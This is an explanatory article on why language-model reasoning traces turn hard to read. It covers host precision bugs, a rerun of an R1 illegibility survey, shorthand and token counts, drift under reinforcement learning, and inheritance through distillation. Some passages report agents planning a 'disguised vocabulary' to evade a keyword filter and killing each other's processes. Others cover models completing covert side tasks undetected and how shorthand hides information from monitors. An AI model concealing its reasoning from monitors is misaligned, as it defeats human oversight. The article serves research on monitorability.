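R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they fill about 1,340 gigabytes of memory. Storing them in 8 bits halves that but rounds them more coarsely, which engineers call quantization. A common 8-bit format has eight values from 1 up to 2, so it stores 1.3 as 1.25. A common 16-bit format has 128 values in the same interval and stores 1.3 as about 1.297. Hosts usually rescale the numbers in groups to limit the rounding error.

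Rounding errors partly cancel when the model adds up many terms, but they still shift the logits slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one ranks first, and the trace then differs from that point on, though it isn't necessarily worse. Rounding produces gibberish only if it is severe enough to close large gaps between sensible and senseless tokens.

A model served at low precision is therefore not necessarily damaged. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits, and NVIDIA describes the savings in time and memory as "lossless". R1's files are labeled 8-bit on the site where DeepSeek released them, so a host that offers R1 at 8 bits may be running the model as published.

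Short tests can miss a host's mistakes in handling precision. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models, and released a set of tests for hosts. One test uses problems from a mathematics competition and allows up to 98,304 tokens per response, because rounding faults show up in long outputs, such as reasoning traces.

Bugs can do more harm than rounding. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. People who wrote to Claude in English could find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some of the code it wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

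Another of Anthropic's bugs came from mixed precision. Some steps in the calculation used 16 bits and others used 32, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded. In the worked example, that would leave only the 50,000 unlikely tokens to choose from. A later attempt to fix this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut gave completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

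Foreign characters in a trace can thus have very different origins. In GPT-5.3-Codex they often made sense as substitutes for English words, which would be unlikely if they came from random corruption. A character that makes no sense is more likely to be an error, though the host is not always responsible. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that DeepSeek-V3.1 often inserted the Chinese character 极 into file paths, and added that the next version of the model had fixed the problem. DeepSeek describes that version, V3.1-Terminus, as reducing mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters". At least part of the cause was therefore probably in the model, rather than in the editor or the host.

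### The survey that found R1 illegible

Mistaking the host's errors for the model's can distort research as well as casual reading. For a time, Jose's 2025 survey was the main evidence from outside OpenAI's models that reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces illegible. It tested ten reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six versions of Claude. It also tested four models that Jose classed as non-reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models distilled from R1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow.

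R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero 4.59 and QwQ 3.78. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to normal language for the final answer. Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, mainly because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist doubted the R1 result. In nostalgebraist's own use, R1's traces had usually been fluent, even on long and difficult problems. The published examples looked like "token soup", as if tokens had been picked at random from the whole vocabulary. The researcher had seen badly configured hosts produce such text in both traces and answers, and predicted that it would vary from host to host.

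Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. Jose replied that some hosts had returned readable traces from R1, but that these hosts were marked as running it at reduced precision. With those hosts filtered out, illegible traces appeared fairly consistently. If the labels were accurate, the illegible traces came from the undegraded R1.

### The same test on another host

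In 2026 nostalgebraist settled most of this by rerunning Jose's code, as described in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs drew three responses to each of the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions, without the multiple-choice options, and used GPT-4o as the grader. A host called Targon had handled every request in Jose's run, but it no longer offered R1 through OpenRouter. So nostalgebraist used Novita instead, after rejecting another host whose responses often lacked a final answer. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both Targon and Novita ran R1 at 8-bit precision.

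| Result | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Partially correct answers | 23% | 31% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

The highest score on Novita was 5. Only three traces received it, and the grader's comments on them mention repetition and complicated chemical notation. Jose's paper reported that 29% of traces scored above 7. nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the shared data and calculated the 20% shown in the table, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

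The drop from about 60 highly illegible traces in 300 to none is too large to be chance. Wrong answers fell by about three times as much as random variation would typically produce, but the rise in fully correct answers is small enough to be luck. Most of the improvement was from wrong to partially correct.

Accuracy helps show which host was at fault. Legibility alone can't, because a damaged copy of R1 might conceivably write more plainly than a sound one, but damage is unlikely to make a model better at science. Unless Novita was secretly running a better model, its version was closer to what DeepSeek had trained.

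nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more. Targon's answers to these were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It selects questions on which Targon's runs went especially badly, and a fresh set of runs would tend to do better on them even on an equally faulty host. The overall fall from 40% to 29% doesn't have this problem.

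The re-run doesn't show what was wrong with Targon's version. Both hosts apparently used 8 bits, so their stated precision doesn't explain the difference, though one may have done the rounding badly. Different sampling settings or a bug like Anthropic's could also have produced the token soup.

The final answers in Jose's study were coherent, which counts against blaming the host, because a fault in drawing tokens should affect answers as well as traces. But answers are much shorter, so stray tokens have fewer chances to appear and accumulate, and the switch from trace to answer may return the model to a familiar kind of text. In nostalgebraist's experience, bad hosts sometimes corrupted answers too.

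The two runs give a rough likelihood ratio for judging whether gibberish in an R1 trace points to a faulty host. Zero cases in 300 traces are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so a score of 7 or more is at least 20 times as likely on a host like Targon as on one like Novita. One such trace would raise a 10% suspicion that the host was faulty to about 69%. The calculation treats the 300 traces as independent and uses only two hosts, but few findings about odd text support a ratio this large.

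### What survives of the survey

In a reply to nostalgebraist, Jose called the result pretty convincing evidence that bad hosting had contaminated the data, and said that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose added that the study should have measured R1's ability on several hosts to find out which ones were running it properly, instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing the R1 result.

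A fault on R1's host would affect more than R1's own score. Jose compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 to argue that reinforcement learning was to blame, but such a fault would make the two models differ even if training had not. Because traces are longer than ordinary answers, the fault would have more room to compound. Hosting could also explain some of Claude's advantage in legibility, because Anthropic serves Claude itself or through a few large partners that it holds to strict standards, while anyone can host R1 or QwQ.

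The finding that traces become less legible on harder questions also needs caution, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces. Jose adjusted for this by dividing by length, but if each stray token makes the next more likely, a trace twice as long contains more than twice as much gibberish, and dividing by length removes only part of the effect of length.

Jose thinks other parts of the study still hold, chiefly the QwQ experiments on whether a model uses its illegible text. Jose suspects, but isn't confident, that QwQ's results depend less on the host. The re-run covered only R1, so it didn't test this.

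nostalgebraist had written that the illegible text wasn't helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose objected that such text might help somewhat, though less than the readable reasoning the model could have written, and that this would still be a problem for anyone trying to monitor the reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed, and said the claim was only that the illegible text didn't help compared with readable reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping early, but did not test this.

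Jose also argued that Bronson Schoen's broader claim, that reinforcement learning makes wording drift unless developers prevent it, holds up fairly well without the paper. Schoen relies on evidence that never passed through OpenRouter, such as DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero and the changing use of "watchers" in o3, so a bad host could not explain it.

Schoen had earlier complained that critics explained away each case of illegible text by blaming a different fault in the training set-up, a method that can account for anything after the fact. Hosting is a better explanation in one respect, because nostalgebraist predicted, before running the test, that the gibberish would vary between hosts. A second prediction, that DeepSeek's own service would show little or no gibberish, can no longer be tested because DeepSeek has stopped offering R1 there.

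R1's fluent traces on Novita could result from the steps DeepSeek took to avoid R1-Zero's poor readability, so the re-run does not show that reinforcement learning leaves traces readable.

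## Shorthand and dense jargon: is it really compression?

If odd text persists on a properly configured host, the cause must be in the model. 1a3orn has read hundreds of traces from openly available models and found that clipped shorthand is by far the most common kind of hard-to-read text. A popular explanation is that developers reward short traces because every token costs money, and models respond by compressing their reasoning.

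### How a length penalty enters the reward

Under the simplest length penalty, an attempt at a problem earns

reward = c − α × L

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens and α is the price of a token. Suppose that α is 0.0001. A correct trace of 5,000 tokens then earns 0.5, while a correct trace of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6, so training favours the shorter one.

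A trace's length is its number of steps multiplied by the average number of tokens per step. The model can therefore cut 1,000 tokens from a 5,000-token trace by leaving out a fifth of the steps or by using a fifth fewer tokens for each step. Leaving out steps can lower the chance of a correct answer, and a drop of ten percentage points would cancel the 0.1 reward gained by saving those tokens. Terser wording doesn't lower that chance as long as the model can still work from it, so a length penalty should favour fewer tokens per step wherever the steps themselves are needed.

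The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several refinements, most of which protect accuracy. One softens the penalty on long responses so that the model can still reason at length about difficult questions. Another adjusts the penalty per token during training according to how often the model is right. Developers can also reward brevity only when every attempt at a problem is correct, or put a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it.

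Length penalties shorten responses. In one comparison in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a small model's average response fell from about 2,780 tokens to about 1,290 after training with a penalty, and the researchers report good accuracy. Correct and incorrect responses both shrank by about half. But these averages don't show how the model saved the tokens. It could have checked its work less often, without abbreviating anything.

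### What the compression explanation predicts

Compression means conveying the same content in fewer symbols. A length penalty counts tokens rather than letters, so if the shorthand is compression, writing it out in full should take more tokens. The model should also be at least as accurate with the shorthand as without it.

High accuracy alone can't confirm that odd text is compressed reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* also reports high accuracy alongside nonsense tokens, but nonsense tokens that leave accuracy unchanged make the reasoning longer, not more compressed.

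Information theory suggests that a model using an efficient shorthand would cut predictable words first, because they carry the least information. The information in a word, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the reader would have given it beforehand. A word that the reader expected with 95% probability carries about 0.07 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10.

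Reasoning traces contain many predictable words. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) distinguish easily predicted "structural" tokens, which belong to recurring phrases that hold the reasoning together, from less predictable "organic" tokens, which carry the content specific to the problem. They use this difference to compress traces with what they call supertokens. If a phrase like "let me check that again" had its own token, a model could save several tokens each time it used the phrase without losing any information.

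### Counting tokens in DeepSeek V3.2

1a3orn looked for savings of this kind in the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. 1a3orn could generate new ones as needed, so the model had almost certainly not seen them before, but they require only a narrow range of reasoning.

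V3.2 began its traces in fairly complete sentences and became terser as it went on. It dropped verbs, and forms of "to be" became rarer at different temperatures. It also left out more spaces after punctuation marks, as in "1,2,3,4". Occasionally a Chinese expression such as 至少 ("at least") appeared in the middle of English reasoning, despite the reward for consistency.

All of this looks like an effort to save tokens. V3.2 also gave the animals shorter names, however, and 1a3orn checked what those names cost:

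| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

Tokenizers give common strings their own tokens, and "Dog" is far more common than "Dg". None of these four short names saves a token, and two of them each use an extra one. V3.2 also used tokens to list the short names, which only later savings could have offset.

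The abbreviations did not save tokens in the passage that 1a3orn tested, which came from later in a trace, after V3.2 had set them up. The passage took 92 tokens, about 3% more than the 89 it took with the full words restored.

This comparison tests only the abbreviated words, because 1a3orn left the rest of the passage unchanged and didn't restore any missing verbs. Leaving "is" out of "Dog is before Cat" probably saves a token, and a reader can easily supply the verb. Missing spaces are harder to judge, because many tokens already include the space before a word. V3.2's shorthand therefore seems to mix changes that save tokens with changes that save nothing or make the trace longer.

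*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists token efficiency among the model's limitations and says that it typically needs more tokens than models like Gemini-3.0-Pro to match their output quality. This is only indirect evidence about the model's wording, because V3.2 may simply take more steps. Still, one would expect a model with an efficient private notation to need fewer tokens.

### Imitating hurried notes

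1a3orn's alternative explanation is that V3.2 imitates the way people write when they work through a problem quickly. Its training text includes this kind of writing, in which people shorten words to save letters, as in "Dg" for "Dog". A model that copies the style will copy the abbreviations too, even when they don't reduce the number of tokens it has to generate.

Spelling mistakes in Chinese support this explanation. In one trace, a model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, roughly "also don't know". The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced dào. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. Models don't type this way, and the mistake doesn't shorten the phrase, so the model most likely learned it from text that people typed. That text needn't have been notes on a problem, because people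 make the same mistake in chat messages.

Imitation and the length penalty may both contribute to V3.2's terse style. Hurried notes are usually shorter than polished prose, so a penalty could push a model towards the whole style, including the parts that save no tokens. Training might then be slow to remove those parts, because at the penalty rate used earlier, three wasted tokens lower the reward by 0.0003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The token count is good evidence that V3.2 had not developed an efficient code, but it doesn't rule out the penalty as the reason for the terseness.

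It is also unclear why the traces become terser as they go on. The simple penalty applies equally to every token, so on its own it doesn't explain why the traces start in full sentences. The model may need fewer words once it has introduced the animals and the rules, which would be compression. Or each clipped sentence may make another more likely, since a language model tends to continue in the style of the text so far.

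One passage from one kind of puzzle is a small sample, and the comparison did not include accuracy. Another model, or V3.2 on other problems, might use abbreviations that do save tokens. 1a3orn read more widely and found the same note-like style in several model families, but reported an overall impression rather than a count.

Even if the style is entirely human, it may be hard to read. In the discussion of the study, one participant compared o3's traces from before its safety training to personal phone notes, written in a shorthand that had evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read. 1a3orn is more optimistic about dense writing, because a good essay is far denser than a typical trace and still readable. But essayists write for other people, and a reward based only on the final answer gives a model no such reason to be clear.

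### The card puzzle in Mythos 5's training

Larger recent models may behave differently from V3.2. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's traces are denser, usually because they use jargon or a telegraphic style, and that passages are only rarely almost completely illegible. Early users also complained that the model wrote densely and volunteered fewer explanations of its work, so the style may not be limited to reasoning traces.

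Mythos 5's illegible passages came from a few training environments in which it worked for a long time and began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. A card puzzle produced the most extreme examples and the highest rate of illegible text. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most long attempts its writing gradually became incomprehensible.

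Some of the published passage is easier to decode than it looks. The puzzle seems to have spaces, called cells, that hold one card each. The trace lists "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". The number of cards in brackets plus the number after them is always three, so the notation probably records which cards are in the cells and how many cells are free. Elsewhere the trace lists four cards followed by "FOUR" and a row of skulls, which fits a plan that needs one cell too many. The notation is consistent and close to what a card player might write.

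"{6♠ 9♥}+1" records the cells much more briefly than a sentence with the same content, so it is probably real compression, though Anthropic does not give token counts for the passage. Other features look wasteful. Hyphens separate most of the words, where spaces would often add no tokens. Each group of skulls follows a note that some move is impossible or forced, so the skulls seem to mark dead ends, but one skull would be enough. The number of skulls doesn't appear to have a fixed meaning, since "FULL" is followed by two in one place and three in another.

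Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Tool calls have to follow a format that software accepts, and developers train models to write readable replies, but neither requirement applies to the middle of a trace. This is a simpler explanation than the suspicion that the model was tidying up for an audience. Anthropic's review also found no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

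In a separate incident, some Mythos 5 agents did plan to change their wording to avoid detection. Anthropic had set agents to work on mathematics problems, and some that were accidentally sharing files and computing resources began shutting down one another's processes. Some agents wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed only one such episode. It is a much stronger case of concealment than the card puzzle because the agents stated why they wanted to change their words, and the card puzzle trace contains no such statement.

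### "PHEW" and the other exclamations in Fable 5's trace

The leaked Fable 5 trace that Alberto satirized appeared on Reddit in July 2026. *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that a user gave the model a Codeforces programming contest problem and it hit its reasoning length limit. On a second, easier problem, instead of going straight to an answer, the model produced a long string of fragments, including "DATA DATA DATA. GO.", "GRRR", "blocked?! WRONG.", "PHEW" and "I'M DROWNING — EMPIRICS!!!".

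One widely shared post on X described the text as a private language that the model had invented. The post also noted that irritated exclamations appeared while the model was working on a difficulty and relieved ones after it had solved it. On this reading, the exclamations separate stages of work, with "PHEW" marking the end of a problem, "blocked?! WRONG." the rejection of a claim, and "GO" the start of the next attempt.

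If that reading is right, "PHEW" might count as compression, because it replaces a sentence such as "That resolves the difficulty, so the method still works." Repeating "DATA" three times is harder to explain as a way of saving tokens. People also write "phew" at the same point in their own work, so the model could equally be imitating informal notes. A reader would need many traces, not just a few screenshots, to check whether "PHEW" regularly comes just after a solved difficulty and whether the model does worse when someone removes it.

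The screenshots match Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, but the user posted them because they were strange, so they can't show how often Fable 5 writes like this.

### Which quirks save tokens

The best candidates for real compression are compact records, like the list of cards in the cells, and omitted words that a reader can predict. A Chinese word in an English sentence might also qualify. If 至少 is a single token, it is shorter than "at least", which normally takes two.

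Abbreviations like "Dg", misspelled Chinese phrases and rows of skulls look like compression but aren't. "Disclaim disclaim vantage" doesn't even look like it, because an efficient shorthand would remove predictable repeats first.

Counting tokens can therefore test whether a quirk is compression. Terse wording alone isn't enough to show that it is, because imitation or a fault in training can produce the same look. Treating "Dg" as the beginnings of a secret language reads too much into it, and the token count is evidence against that interpretation too.

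### How real compression can cost a monitor information

Even a shorthand that passes the test can make a trace harder to monitor. A model can safely leave out a word it could have predicted, but a monitor that predicts words differently may not be able to fill it in. Suppose the model would have given a missing word a probability of 95%, while the monitor can only guess between two equally likely words. Leaving the word out removes 0.07 bits for the model and a full bit for the monitor. With ten such gaps, the monitor has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling them all correctly.

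Shorthand may leave out the words that matter for safety. For example, an agent might write "user ok → del" instead of "The user probably approved this, so I'll delete the files". The short version is easy to understand, but it drops "probably", so a monitor might conclude that the user had agreed when the agent was only guessing.

Compression can also weaken the link between a trace and ordinary language. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes the argument that learning to predict human writing teaches models to use words in their usual senses. Dropping "is" hardly weakens the link, but inventing jargon does, because the monitor has to work out what each new term means from a trace that may never define it.

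A length penalty can remove whole reasoning steps as well as words, and an outsider can't recover the missing steps by expanding the shorthand. Expanding it also wouldn't reveal reasoning the model never wrote down, such as Mythos 5's reasoning about graders.

Density is still a poor measure of how well a model can evade a monitor, as the comparison of Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview showed. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes these abilities, rather than density, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that testers found the newest versions clearer communicators than earlier ones. That finding concerns how the models communicate with people,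 and their reasoning traces could be as dense as before.

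## Drift, leftover tokens and habits inherited through distillation

Training can make a trace odd without making it shorter and without the model hiding anything. Wording can drift because nothing in training constrains it. Useless words can survive because they happened to appear in successful attempts. A new model trained on an older model's traces can copy both habits.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to mix languages

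R1-Zero is the best-documented case of drift, because DeepSeek published its training method. DeepSeek started with a base model trained on a large amount of English and Chinese text. The model generated 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for placing the reasoning and answer between the right markers. The program did not score the wording of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

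The model's wording changed too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a sudden rise in the use of "wait" as the model learned to recheck its work, which any reader can follow. But the model also began to mix English and Chinese in a single trace. The reward didn't depend on wording, so it didn't discourage the mixing.

The recipe had one restraint on drift, a small penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of a reference copy. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step training run, so the penalty could slow the drift but couldn't keep the model near the language it had started with.

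### The language-consistency reward and its cost

For R1, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on readable examples. Some of these were R1-Zero's own traces, which human annotators had filtered and corrected, according to Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

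A 1,000-word English trace with 50 Chinese words receives a reward of 0.95. DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the company accepted the loss because people find the resulting traces easier to read.

The formula counts words regardless of whether they make sense. "Disclaim disclaim vantage" contains only English words, so it would earn the full reward of 1. The reward can therefore reduce language mixing without stopping a model from repeating English words or using them in new senses.

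The lost performance raises the question of whether readable reasoning always has a price. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, but their definition of drift matters here. They measure it as

drift = average over problems x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where P is the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y, π is the model's probability of writing them, and the sum covers all traces and answers. The result is very large if the model almost never writes something that people do write. People make mistakes, so a model that stops making them drifts without limit on this measure, even if its traces are in perfect English.

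The proof relies on this effect, so it doesn't show that plain wording reduces accuracy. Sullivan and Koller argue that a change in the answers alone still counts as drift, because a trace that used to lead to a wrong answer must have changed its meaning if it now leads to a right one. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that people can follow but seldom produce. DeepSeek's small loss of accuracy is better evidence that plain wording has this effect, though it comes from one model and one rather crude reward.

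### When wording drifts

Sullivan and Koller's experiments help more to explain when drift happens. They suspected that drift occurs when a model learns new skills. If a model can already solve a problem, training only has to make its existing good attempts more frequent, and those are in ordinary language. If it can't, training has to find new behaviour, which may come with new wording.

This would explain why, of the three small models, only Qwen was as readable after fine-tuning as before. Its base version already gave a correct answer somewhere in its output about 61% of the time, and much of what it learned was to stop writing after answering. The other two had more to learn. Llama rose from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from about 3% to 12%. One Llama trace confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

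To measure this, the researchers showed other models part of a trace, without the problem, and had them guess the answer the trace was heading for. A trace might be harder to follow only because its reasoning is worse, so they also compared versions with similar accuracy, and the gap remained. They then repeated the test using sibling models as readers, which had the same starting point and training problems and differed only in the random choices made during training. The Llama and Gemma siblings followed one another's traces less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

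Three models and one set of school mathematics problems can't establish a general rule, and the drift was far milder than o3's. But the sibling result is a reason for caution about using a closely related model as a monitor.

Drift in the meaning of words is harder to measure than mixed languages. People stick to the shared meanings of words partly because listeners would otherwise misunderstand them. A model's trace has no such listener during training, so a word like "watchers" can spread from one use to a related one without being corrected. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen observes that o3's traces contain a lot of reasoning that seems useless for finding the answer, so the wording can change a lot before it reduces the model's reward.

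### How training rewards useless words

A word can also become common without meaning anything, because reinforcement learning usually credits an attempt as a whole. In the method DeepSeek used, each attempt at a problem gets a credit of

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts at that problem. Every token in the attempt shares the same A. Roughly speaking, training makes the tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

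Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. Each correct attempt then gets a credit of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If "vantage" appears once in each of three attempts, two of which happen to be correct, its credits add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about 2.9. Training therefore makes the word more likely, even though it did nothing to make the attempts correct.

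If the word has nothing to do with success, such luck should cancel out over many problems. But the word may tend to appear near something useful, such as just before the model checks its work, and then it shares the credit for the checking. It may also become so common that it appears in all 16 attempts. Its credits then add up to zero, because the positive and negative credits in a group always balance, so comparing the attempts can no longer remove it.

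Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) describes the general principle that training reinforces text correlated with reward, whether or not the text causes the reward. Biddulph compares the leftover text to vestigial organs and suggests asking why traces like this one were correlated with high reward during training, instead of how the trace helps the model.

Biddulph tested the idea on a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to judge loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned the rule but wrote traces about other things. Biddulph predicted that it no longer needed the traces, and Arditi checked by forcing it to answer immediately. Its answers matched the rule 99.5% of the time with a trace, compared with 73.6% without one under the original prompt and 81.3% without one under a prompt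 that didn't ask for reasoning.

Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, since changing only the prompt recovered almost eight points, but the traces may also have helped the model. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when it wrote no trace.

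Another result from the loan experiments supports the principle more directly. With some hidden rules, such as approving applicants with a positive net income, mentioning the relevant fact usually led the untrained model to the right answer, and training tended to make the model mention it more often. With others, such as approving only applicants with a negative net income, mentioning the fact usually led to the wrong answer, and training tended to make the model mention it less often. The model learned both kinds of rule, and its wording followed what had accompanied success early in training.

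A commenter on Biddulph's post objected that a length penalty should remove useless text, and Biddulph largely agreed. The credit formula suggests that this depends on how hard the problem is. When all 16 attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the small standard deviation gives even a slightly shorter attempt substantial credit. When only some attempts succeed, correctness affects the credit far more than a few wasted tokens do. Filler should therefore be most likely to survive on hard problems. o3 did use odd words more often on hard science questions, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show that this is the reason.

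### Gibberish alongside good accuracy

Some small mathematics models produced nonsense tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. In one set-up, researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from R1 and trained it at a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for unpredictable choices. Its accuracy rose or held steady while tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" built up in the middle of readable arithmetic. When the researchers trained at a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, they saw few or no nonsense tokens on the same problems.

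In another set-up, the researchers rewarded the model for moving away from its original probabilities. It often solved the problem in plain English and then added a long string of junk, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. This is an easy way to earn the reward, because text written after the solution can't spoil it. At a low temperature, the model's output often stayed readable with the same reward.

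The researchers describe these training pressures as partly unrealistic, so the experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Schoen points to a case from ordinary development, Meta's coding model CWM. Meta reports that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when some attempts that contain it succeed. Meta saw this especially in software tasks where the model worked as an agent. Those attempts are long, so the credit for one success is spread over more text.

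Leftover tokens can acquire a use. Schoen's best guess is that o3 first repeated "illusions" and similar words for no good reason, then sometimes began to use them meaningfully. Schoen roughly estimates that such words make sense about a third of the time. The same word can therefore be a leftover in one sentence and have a drifted meaning in the next, so a reader who has decoded one use can't assume that the others mean the same.

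### How a model inherits another's mannerisms

Distillation can pass on any of these habits, because fine-tuning on a trace raises the probability of everything in it. Companies also distil from their own models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how a company can run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the answers or traces from successful runs, and mix them into later training data. An old model can shape a new one this way without anybody choosing to preserve its behaviour.

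Checking the answers doesn't remove useless words from the traces. If 60% of the successful traces contain such a word, about 60% of the next model's training examples will too. The new model then starts reinforcement learning already in the habit of using the word, and if nearly every attempt contains it, comparing attempts will barely reduce its use.

A developer can keep odd habits from passing to the next model by filtering or rewriting the traces before training on them, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's. Filtering is harder if almost every trace contains something odd, since a strict filter would leave few examples. 1a3orn guesses that companies filter lightly because they are wary of throwing away useful reasoning.

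### Where the GPT-5 models got "marinade"

"Marinade" is another odd word that o3 often uses. It also appears in METR's excerpts from GPT-5's traces, along with "illusions" and "overshadow", and excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look similar. Outsiders can only infer why the traces resemble each other. 1a3orn thinks that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. Others have suggested that the models share a base model, or that GPT-5 is o3 with more training.

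A shared base model can't be the whole explanation. Schoen reports that o3's odd words started out about as rare as in ordinary web text and became common during capabilities training. The base model therefore didn't have the habit, though it may have had a tendency to develop it.

Experiments with small models give mixed evidence on how strong such a tendency can be. Sullivan and Koller's sibling runs drifted differently from the same starting point, which makes it less likely that two training runs would independently produce "marinade". But in the high-temperature experiments, separate runs from one starting model produced some of the same nonsense tokens. Similar training problems could add to the resemblance.

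Inheritance seems the more likely explanation for a whole set of shared words, because otherwise the same accidents would have had to happen twice. It wouldn't have to affect every OpenAI model, and Schoen says that the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows none of this degraded language.

The GPT-5 models are not independent evidence about what reinforcement learning does, because all the "marinades" go back either to one training run, if the models copied the words from o3, or to one shared base model.

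GPT-5 sometimes left a blank between quotation marks where a word should be, which o3 did not do. GPT-5.3-Codex used far more non-Latin text than earlier models. These habits must have arisen or grown after o3, so they provide evidence that o3's traces don't.

### o3 before its safety training

The best evidence on how o3's language changed comes from a checkpoint that OpenAI saved after capabilities training but before any safety training. Schoen had access to it, and OpenAI has released a few full transcripts. The odd vocabulary already appears in this checkpoint's reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* quotes a passage that includes "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The words before the colon are obscure, but the rest of the passage is a coherent argument about what a test might be measuring.

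Schoen reports that the long runs of "disclaim disclaim illusions" found in the released o3 were much rarer in the checkpoint from before safety training. That training included deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces to teach it to reason about written safety rules. The finding surprised Schoen, who had previously blamed reinforcement learning for all of the degradation and now thinks the safety training was largely responsible for these runs.

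The comparison covers every change between the checkpoint and the release, so it can't show that fine-tuning alone was the cause. Schoen grants that it doesn't prove fine-tuning has to damage legibility. The result would fit 1a3orn's suggestion that two learned habits can interfere with each other, but nobody has published a test of that.

If the loops came with later fine-tuning, lines like "disclaim disclaim vantage" are poor evidence of what rewarding answers alone produces, though both sides had treated them as its extreme result. The milder text from the checkpoint is better evidence. The finding also undermines the assumption that training directly on traces makes them more readable. Sullivan and Koller's proof that fine-tuning limits drift still stands, but traces can be very repetitive within that limit.

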